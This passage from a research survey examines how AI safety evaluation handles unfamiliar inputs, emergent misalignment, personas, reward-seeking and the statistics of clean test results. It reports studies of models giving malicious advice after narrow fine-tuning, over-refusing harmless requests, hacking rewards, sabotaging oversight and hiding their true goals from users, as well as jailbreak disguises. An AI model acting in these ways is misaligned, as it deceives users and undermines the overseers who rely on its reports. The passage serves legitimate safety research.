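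An input that lies between two others may not produce predictable behaviour either. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) describes an experiment that moved gradually from one sentence's embeddings to another's. In about 20% of cases, the outputs along the way differed from what simple interpolation between the two ends would give.

### Distance and unsafe answers

There is little direct evidence on whether distance from the training data predicts unsafe answers. The closest experiment concerns the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from a safety-training set and had GPT-4o remove the harmful part. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about accessing it legally. They then reworded the harmless versions in three steps, each less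 similar to the original. The table shows the percentage refused before and after safety training, for a Llama 3 model whose earlier safeguards had been removed and for an ordinary Llama 2 chat model.

| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
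| Some details dropped | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| General intent only | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Refusals become less common as the wording moves away from the training examples. Llama 2 also refused the vaguer requests less often before safety training, so part of its decline has another cause. Safety training raised its refusal rate by 45 to 50 points for the first three versions of the requests, but by only 29 points for the last. In a separate test on ordinary requests, the ones Llama 2 refused were closer to the harmless versions in its hidden layers than the ones it answered were.

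Closeness is only part of the explanation. After training on the harmful requests together with about 22,000 ordinary instructions, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, which hardly resemble requests for help with a crime. When Xue and colleagues replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples modelled on the harmful requests, the figure fell to 1%. The experiment also leaves open whether harmful requests are more likely to get an answer the further they are from safety training. This can't be assumed, because Neuwinger and colleagues found that one Llama model was safer in translation than in English.

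Evidence from safety filters is mixed. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard, a model that screens prompts, does well on familiar data but is weaker on unsafe prompts that differ greatly from its training data. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that the Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall in a benchmark of seven kinds of misalignment. But in *MAADBench* (2026), which covers systems of several interacting AI agents, a nearest-neighbour method did not rank anomalies significantly better than chance (p = 0.63), while language models asked to spot the anomalies directly did.

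Another difficulty is that two texts can be close in an embedding without having much to do with each other for the model. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Training on the closest texts they had found in Olmo's own training data barely changed it. (Those texts were not very close, with a similarity of at most about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.)

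A more direct measure is how much a training step on one prompt changes the model's answer to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) used a measure of this kind and found high similarity between toxic prompts and harmless ones that merely look toxic. This helps explain why refusals spread from the toxic prompts to the harmless ones. The measure is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but it requires access to the model's internals.

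### What an evaluator could measure

Of the measures considered here, distance in the model's activations, preferably scaled by the usual spread in each direction, has the best support. Hull membership has almost no support. An estimate of intrinsic dimension describes a collection of points but does not show where a new input lies relative to the training data. It can still help classify prompts. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, estimated it from each prompt's tokens at each layer and used the results to separate malicious from benign prompts with 90 to 95% accuracy. But their classifier learned from labelled examples of both, so it recognises malicious prompts that resemble those examples and does not measure how unfamiliar a prompt is.

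A prompt's distance from the test set is much easier to calculate than its distance from everything the model was trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues could search all of Olmo 3's later training data but only a 1% sample of its pretraining data, and outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models. An evaluator always has the test prompts, so she could measure how far each one is from the rest and set a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. If 20% of real prompts were farther than that from the test set, the test would clearly have missed a large part of what the model receives in use.

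A prompt may be close to the test set in every respect the activations capture and still differ in the one that matters, so a small distance doesn't show that the tests cover it. The dogs were mistaken for cats for the same reason. A large distance means only that an input is unfamiliar. To learn whether unfamiliar inputs are also more dangerous for a given model, the evaluator has to grade its answers at different distances and see whether the failure rate rises with distance.

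## Whether harmful behaviours recombine what models were trained on

Distance from the training data is a property of a model's inputs, but the harm is in its outputs, and we can ask whether those are new as well. A harmful output rarely repeats a training text word for word. It may still recombine things the model met in training, much as a new crime novel puts familiar kinds of people and schemes into a fresh plot. Or it may have no recognisable source there at all. (Recombination in this sense is looser than interpolation in the hull sense, and there is no agreed way to measure it.)

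Whether a harmful behaviour recombines training data depends on which data we mean. Models are first pretrained on a large body of text, then fine-tuned on a smaller set of examples. When a chatbot recommends robbing a bank, the behaviour may be absent from its fine-tuning data but familiar from the crime stories in its pretraining data. If most harmful behaviour is like this, testers can list in advance much of what to look for, because people have already written about it. The list will have gaps if some harmful behaviour arises during training without precedent in human text.

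### Narrow training, broad misconduct

The main evidence for recombination comes from an experiment by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no comment or warning. As they expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. To their surprise, it also began to answer unrelated questions maliciously. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave blatantly harmful or illegal advice, and praised Nazi ideology. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

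Betley and colleagues measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They sampled answers at random, had GPT-4o score each one for harm, and left out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original model 0%. After fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The questions were selected for this purpose, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use.

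Three control experiments narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The latter model complied with harmful requests but did not become malicious elsewhere, whereas the insecure-code model typically still refused them. In the third control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code, for example for teaching, and the broad misconduct again did not appear. This control is the most informative because the model learned to write the same code, and only what the code implied about its writer had changed.

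In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect outside code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money, and its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

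Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. They gave high scores to wrong answers from the reasoning model o3-mini. A score contains much less information than a full example answer, so they suspect that broad misconduct is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it.

Recombination is even clearer in a case where the fine-tuning data contained no bad behaviour. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, a co-author of the insecure-code study, said his team had fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical details, such as a favourite composer, that together fit Adolf Hitler. The team excluded politics, and someone checking the examples one at a time would have found nothing to remove. The model still gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed Hitler's political views, which it must have taken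 from pretraining.

### Personas inside the model

If fine-tuning brings out a character the model has already learned, the model should contain some trace of that character before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues looked for this trace with a sparse autoencoder. This kind of autoencoder rewrites activations as a very long list of features, only a few of them active at a time, whereas the autoencoders described earlier compress activations through a narrow layer. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise.

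Wang and colleagues' list had 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers and picked 1,000 candidates whose activity had risen. They then "steered" the model with each candidate by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations, and observed how its answers changed. Ten features strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, including a Nazi war criminal and a villain in fan fiction. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

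The toxic persona feature also became more active before the behavioural test detected any misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the examples were wrong for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the test score was still zero. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code then removed nearly all of its misalignment, which is easier to explain if the original fine-tuning had mainly switched the model to a different character than if it had built a new set of motives.

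Later work tested more directly whether the persona exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of persona directions in a model before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the model without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. So the misconduct is broad but uneven, and where it appears seems to depend partly on what was in the model before fine-tuning.

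The origin of these features is harder to establish. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four openly available models and searched a million web pages for those that most activated the misalignment features. Because the models' pretraining data are secret, the pages came from a similar public collection. The top pages included stories about villains, accounts of domination and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

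Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on such pages, but this did not reproduce the misconduct as they had expected it might. With pages tidied into a question-and-answer form, the best result was 4.6% misaligned answers, from a model that was also incoherent about a third of the time. The rate reached 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherent, when the fine-tuning data was instead new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the same pages as inspiration. Similar examples inspired by random pages gave 4.0% for the same fine-tuned model and settings. The pages' content and the form in which the model receives it therefore both matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role. Showing that the models learned those personas from the pages would require adding or removing the pages during pretraining, which was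 too expensive to try.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn these findings into a general account of AI assistants. To predict human text, a model has to predict what particular people and characters would write, so in pretraining it learns to simulate many of them. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. On this account, training a model on a given answer to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

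Some odd results fit the idea that models recombine what they were trained on. Models fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also started to say that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer would. There is also evidence in models' activations, where researchers found a direction that marks the Assistant. The same direction exists before any assistant training, when it marks helpful, professional human characters.

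According to Evans, pretraining text contains few people who are kind and honest about everything except Python code, and many more who are generally malicious. A generally malicious assistant is therefore the more probable explanation of the fine-tuning examples, which may be why a model goes so far beyond them.

This reasoning is weak because it can be made to fit different outcomes. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so someone could have used the same rule to predict that GPT-4o would merely become sloppy. Emergent misalignment was also known a year before Marks and colleagues published their account, and correctly predicting new results would support it more strongly than explaining old ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) calls the cause of emergent misalignment contested and lists other candidates besides latent personas, including the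 intent or context that the examples imply and properties of the training process itself. The experiments that remove or add persona directions are better evidence than the persona stories, because they test whether changing the supposed cause changes the behaviour.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. At one extreme, every goal an assistant pursues belongs to a simulated character. At the other, the underlying model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as a mask. In an intermediate possibility, training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play.

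In their example of such a mechanism, a pretrained model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so the system deceives its users although none of its characters is lying. Every part of this behaviour is familiar from pretraining, but an auditor looking for the internal signs of a lying character would not find them.

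Some evidence suggests that training after pretraining changes more than the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to decide between a probability puzzle and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's text with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained model it was made from typically gave each result a probability of about half. This could mean that the model has preferences of its own, or only that the Assistant's character also affects other text the model writes.

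### Habits learned from rewards

Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that has no source in human text. Marks and colleagues note that networks starting from random values have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games. Language models start from pretraining instead, and how far reinforcement learning moves them from what they learned there is an open question.

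The best candidate for a harmful habit of this kind is reward-seeking, which means acting to satisfy whatever scores the model in training, whether or not users or developers want this. Its crudest form is reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole, such as by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that successive versions in OpenAI's o3 line of reasoning models reasoned more often about how a task would be graded. According to a forum post, *RL creates split personas*, the same study found that models increasingly followed the grader's preferences as reinforcement learning progressed. The trend may not continue indefinitely, since GPT-5.5 reasoned about grading no more than the late o3-line version did.

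Training a model to cheat also has different effects from training it to give bad advice. When Wang and colleagues trained models to exploit loopholes in real coding tasks, the models scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The usual questions about ruling the world would not have revealed these changes. The toxic persona feature also became more active, so the cheating was at least partly connected to the characters learned in pretraining.

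Reward-seeking may not be new. Students cram for exams, employees game their targets, and a large fictional and technical literature describes AI systems that pursue reward. Evans describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became broadly misaligned. When asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. This closely resembles how AIs behave in cautionary tales. GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking", in which the model pretended to search the web while doing arithmetic, is a better example of novelty because few characters in fiction or people on forums do this.

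Evans thinks that most sophisticated, goal-directed behaviour in current models goes through personas, but that reward hacking may come from a drive that is not fully part of the Assistant persona. *RL creates split personas* suggests instead that training teaches a model to treat a realistic setting as a simulation when the task would otherwise be harmful. There would then be no single character trying to please graders. The published measurements don't settle the question, because both accounts predict more behaviour that suits the grader.

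Some critics expect personas to explain less of a model's behaviour as the amount of reinforcement learning grows. The forum post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that imitating example answers mainly makes one existing character more likely than another, whereas reinforcement learning can do more. Its main evidence is that a model's written reasoning can become harder to read under enough pressure from rewards. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true but is still pessimistic, because no pretraining text contains a real superintelligent AI. A model trained to that level would have to extrapolate, in the everyday sense, how its character would behave, with no guarantee that it would do so in the way people want.

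Marks and colleagues partly agree. They expect much larger post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) to create more opportunities for goals that belong to no persona. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, lists this as one of two main doubts. They add that the persona account did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and models in 2025 were much weaker than they are now.

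Testers need to prepare differently for the two kinds of behaviour. For behaviour that comes from personas, human writing is a good guide to what a model might do, though not to which prompts will bring it out. For habits that come from rewards, testers can learn more from the training itself, especially from what the graders rewarded by mistake, but outside evaluators usually can't see this.

### When abilities reach further than restraint

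A model can also do harm without any change of character. To comply with a harmful request, it must understand the request, be able to answer it, and not refuse. The first two abilities come mostly from pretraining, and the model learns to refuse mostly through safety training.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called the resulting problem mismatched generalisation. It occurs when a request falls outside a model's safety training but within its pretraining. The request may use a language, format or subject that is common enough on the web for the model to follow but too rare in safety training for it to have learned to refuse. They argued that larger models would not solve this, because they understand more kinds of request. A weaker model may be safe from some of these requests only because it cannot understand them. Olmo's unsafe answers to translated requests, after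 a clean result in English, fit this description.

Models' safety is still uneven within English. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models on 46 tests, divided into categories such as topics, programming languages and types of attack. The gap between a model's best and worst category on a test averaged 16.8 points out of 100 for safety alignment, which covers harmful, unethical and toxic content, and 47.0 points for jailbreak robustness, which covers requests disguised to get round a model's refusals. On one safety alignment test, Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories and below 70 in three others.

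These gaps overstate the problem somewhat, because the best and worst of several scores will differ by chance. If a model passes 90% of the time in every category, and a test has ten categories of 50 prompts each, the gap between the best and worst scores will average about 13 points. A gap of 16.8 could be largely noise if the categories are that small. A gap of 47 is much harder to explain this way, because even at a pass rate of 50%, where chance variation is greatest, the same test would give an average gap of only about 22 points.

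The average scores of individual models show a similar unevenness between the two groups of tests (higher is safer).

| Model | Safety alignment | Jailbreak robustness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.4 | 51.8 |
| Claude-3.5 | 99.3 | 70.5 |
| Claude-4.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6 | 99.5 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 handled nearly all the prompts in the first group safely, but only about half of those in the second. Mismatched generalisation would explain this if disguised requests were rare in their safety training. Qwen3.5-27B shows the opposite pattern, as Llama did in translation, so we can't assume that the unfamiliar form is always more dangerous. The two groups also use different prompts and graders, so a difference of a few points between them means little.

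Deniz and colleagues compare the unevenness to overfitting, where a model learns its training examples without the general rule behind them. This is plausible, but they did not examine what each model's safety training contained. Some of the unevenness may also be deliberate, since developers set different limits for different subjects.

A few thousand examples of insecure code can make a model misbehave on almost any subject, yet extensive safety training leaves gaps between categories. Good behaviour also spreads, as the 120 examples of secure code showed, and the apparent difference is largely due to the stricter standard we apply to safety. Researchers will report broad misalignment if a model gives misaligned answers to a fifth of the questions, but nobody would call a model safe because it behaves well four times out of five. Evans points out that with a billion users a month, a one-in-a-thousand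 chance of serious misbehaviour would affect a great many people. Developers also want a very particular kind of good conduct, whereas almost any kind of bad conduct counts as a failure.

### Abilities that are not in the training data

If models could only recombine what they had read, their training data would limit their dangerous abilities. Developers could reduce those abilities by removing the most dangerous material from pretraining, and a model would be unable to help with anything nobody had written down. Whether this limit holds depends on how much later training can add to a model's abilities.

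Some AI developers think that post-training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. Marks and colleagues give the example of a pretrained model that has read good and bad programs and can write either, but often writes mediocre code because that is the more probable continuation. Training it to write good code mainly changes which of these abilities it uses.

Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in pretraining data. In another, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appeared to learn the skill from scratch.

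Comparisons of models' internal features before and after assistant training also suggest that most of the features predate that training. In one comparison, under 1% of the features were specific to the later model. Features that appear only after assistant training often concern typical assistant behaviour, such as refusing a request. But a model's abilities can change substantially even if few of its features are new, because it can also learn to combine old features in new ways.

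The chess result matters most to the hope that pretraining data limit what a model can learn to do. If later training can create even one ability from scratch, the data do not set a firm limit. The difficulty with encryption shows only that some abilities are hard to add. The chess models were small, and solving puzzles is very different from doing anything dangerous. Still, Marks and colleagues think later training probably can teach new abilities, and they expect the view that it only draws out old ones to become less accurate as such training grows.

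A model that only recombined what it had read could still be dangerous, because a new weapon or cyberattack may consist entirely of known parts. To prevent this by removing training documents, developers would have to find every harmless-looking part as well as the openly dangerous texts.

Networks that learned chess and Go without human games suggest that an ability is most likely to outgrow the training data when a model can make many attempts and get a clear result from each. The rules of a game decide who has won, so a network can play a huge number of games and learn from the results. Finding a flaw in software is similar, because an attack on a test system either works or doesn't. Slow laboratory work gives a model far fewer results to learn from, and they are easier to misread. Although this extrapolates from very few examples, removing dangerous documents from pretraining would probably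 do least to limit an ability where a model can find out for itself what works. An evaluator who knows that a topic is missing from the training data therefore still has to test whether the model can do the dangerous thing, and test again when a stronger model arrives.

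## What a clean random test shows about rare failures

An evaluator can try a few thousand prompts, or perhaps a few million, out of an astronomical number of possible ones. If those prompts are sampled at random, the results can be informative about the rest, even if nearly all new inputs lie outside the training data's convex hull. This is because the error of random sampling depends on the number of samples and not on the dimension of the inputs.

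Suppose the evaluator draws n prompts independently from the deployment distribution, gives each to the model once, and has a grader mark every answer as a failure or a pass. Each answer has the same chance p of being a failure, where p is the failure rate, so the n marks are like n flips of a biased coin, however complicated the prompts are. The share of failures in the sample will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 trials and a failure rate of 10%, that is about one percentage point.

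The formula doesn't include the dimension, so the error is the same for a table with five columns as for prompts with 100 million coordinates. Pollsters rely on the same fact when they estimate a country's opinion from 1,000 randomly chosen voters. The formula also holds regardless of how the model works, even if every test input is outside the hull. However, the test inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. The result is also only an average, so it doesn't identify which prompts cause the failures.

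### What zero failures rule out

When failures are rare, the usual outcome is a clean result. Each trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound on the failure rate, we look for the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Olmo's clean result on 200 harmful requests in English would put its failure rate below about 1.5%, if those requests were a random sample of the harmful requests people make in English.

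By the same rule, 3,000 clean trials give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. A model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. The probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

A bound of 1 in 1,000 is weak for a widely used model. If the true failure rate is 1 in a million, a test of 3,000 prompts will find no failures 99.7% of the time, but a model that handles a billion queries a day will fail about 1,000 times daily. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, the evaluator would need 3 million trials without a failure.

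### How far a clean result should shift belief

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. The mathematics, which Kaur calls elementary, goes back to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur compares two hypotheses about the model's failure rate, which is either a worryingly high p or an acceptable rp, where r is a fraction. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, which makes the acceptable rate half the worrying one.

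The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the worrying hypothesis divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

After a clean test, the new odds that the model is worrying are the old odds multiplied by Λ. Kaur expresses the change in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. The table shows the evidence from a test with 520 prompts, the size of the public collection AdvBench.

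| Worrying failure rate | Clean result | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.78 bits towards acceptable | 2.77 bits towards acceptable |
| 1 in 200 | 1.88 bits towards acceptable | 0.88 bits towards acceptable |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.38 bits towards acceptable | 0.63 bits towards worrying |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.038 bits towards acceptable | 0.96 bits towards worrying |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 bits towards acceptable | 1.00 bits towards worrying |

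If an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that the model is acceptable, a clean result raises it to 93% when the worrying rate is 1 in 100, but to just under 51% when the worrying rate is 1 in 10,000. The same clean result can therefore be strong evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones.

Kaur uses the formula to find the lowest failure rate for which a test of a given size can be informative. With 100,000 trials and r = 0.5, a clean result can halve the odds that the model is unsafe only if the worrying rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. That is a low standard. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need to cut the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 clean trials for a rate of 1 in 100, but about 92,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur calls certification below the boundary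 impossible, but this assumes a budget of 100,000 trials. Ten times as many trials would lower the boundary tenfold.

With 520 prompts, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the worrying rate is about 1.3 in 1,000. Kaur emphasises that the clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure above this rate and weaker below it. As the table shows, a single failure can also favour the acceptable hypothesis. At a worrying rate of 1 in 100, for example, we would expect about five failures in 520 trials, so seeing only one suggests the rate is acceptable. A single failure counts against the acceptable hypothesis only when the worrying rate is below about 2.7 in 1,000.

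For rare failures, the weight of a single failure also depends heavily on r. In the table, it approaches one bit only because Kaur's acceptable model fails half as often as the worrying one. If an acceptable model had to fail 1,000 times less often than the worrying one, a single failure would provide nearly 10 bits of evidence, while a clean result would provide only about twice as much as before. This stricter standard seems more appropriate for catastrophic behaviour, because developers want a rate close to zero.

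### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

Kaur's formula also applies to red teaming. Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If a campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because failure is nine times as likely against an acceptable model. One failed campaign therefore provides 3.17 bits of evidence. A passive test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

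If the same campaigns also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Five failed campaigns in a row would then provide slightly less evidence than one did before. And if the two success rates were equal, a failed campaign would provide no evidence at all, however skilled the attackers were. The attack success rates that researchers usually publish therefore don't show how reassuring a failed attack is. (Kaur chose these percentages for illustration and did not measure them.)

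To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, evaluators need a model they know is unsafe in the relevant way. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. The rate against acceptable models is even harder to estimate. Evaluators also have to count campaigns rather than prompts, because an expert who sends 100 prompts, each adapted to the previous answer, has carried out one trial.

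### Eight public test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 questions. The table shows four of the suites. "Chance of detecting a halving" is the probability that a test of two models with failure rates of 1% and 0.5% will show a statistically significant difference.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of detecting a halving | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound after a clean result |
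|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 15% | 78% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 19% | 67% | 0.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 23% | 59% | 0.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59% | 12% | 0.14% |

Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Showing that one model fails half as often as another takes far more, about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the suites is large enough to do this reliably.

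These figures show the most that tests of these sizes could establish, because Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the failure rates. A perfect score on two of the suites, XSTest and SafetyBench, would not bound the rate of harmful answers, because XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz.

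### When trials are not independent

Test collections often contain families of prompts written from the same template, and the prompts within a family are not independent trials. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. With that design effect, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones, and a clean result would give a bound of roughly 2% instead of 0.6%.

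Several answers to one prompt also form a family. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three answers for each combination of prompt and model. In 81.7% of combinations, none of the answers was a failure, while several prompts produced failures all three times. When prompts differ this much, sampling an answer to a new prompt improves the estimate of the overall failure rate more than sampling another answer to an old one.

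Repeated answers are instead useful for learning how the model responds to a particular prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single answer disagreed with the majority on about 7.5% of prompts.

Mixing the two units, prompts and answers, can make a published result hard to interpret. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw a harmful response. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among all 1,640. That number would have been more relevant to users, because they receive individual answers.

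Independence matters even more when failures come in long runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. The probability of a clean result is then

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n−1).

If λ equals p, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. If λ is 1, it reduces to 1 − p, so 3,000 clean trials provide no more evidence than one. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and λ = 0.9, all 3,000 trials come out clean 74% of the time, compared with 5% if they were independent.

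Runs like these are likely in a control system, where conditions persist from one input to the next, and they can also occur across successive turns of one conversation. Testers can largely avoid them by drawing each conversation separately at random. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that assuming that tests are independent sometimes has "little to no" effect on how cautious an assessment is, and sometimes has an effect too large to ignore.

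### What the grader misses

All these formulas count only the failures that the grader detects. If it misses half of them at random, the bound after 3,000 clean trials rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, the test provides no bound on that kind, however many prompts it contains.

False alarms become a problem in large tests. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will flag about 3,000 in a test of 3 million, and someone has to check them before calling the result clean. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes a similar change in conventional software. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method for judging outputs now limit confidence more than they used to.

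Kaur points out that a stricter grader that also counts borderline answers as failures raises the failure rate and may make it high enough for a feasible test to measure. But the test then measures the rate of borderline answers, and estimating the rate of catastrophic ones from it requires forecasting beyond the sample.

The model also has to stay the same. If developers repair a failure and rerun the same prompts, a clean second run is not a random test, because they have adjusted the model to those prompts. They need a fresh sample and have to restart the count of clean trials at zero.

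### Aircraft and self-driving cars

Software engineers debated this about aircraft decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours before failing, which would take over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

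They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers removed bugs. This didn't help, because the last bugs cause failures so rarely. For one program, finding just the final bug that needed fixing would have taken about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. A system with one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Language models have a similar advantage, since developers can run many copies at once without waiting for users. But Butler and Finelli warned that checking an output can take longer than producing it, which is often true of a chatbot's answers.

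*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion. Someone who starts with no view about a system's failure rate, then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should expect an even chance of another 1,000 hours without failure. By the same reasoning, a model that has passed 3,000 prompts without a failure has an even chance of passing another 3,000, but only about a 3 in a million chance of getting through a day of a billion queries without one.

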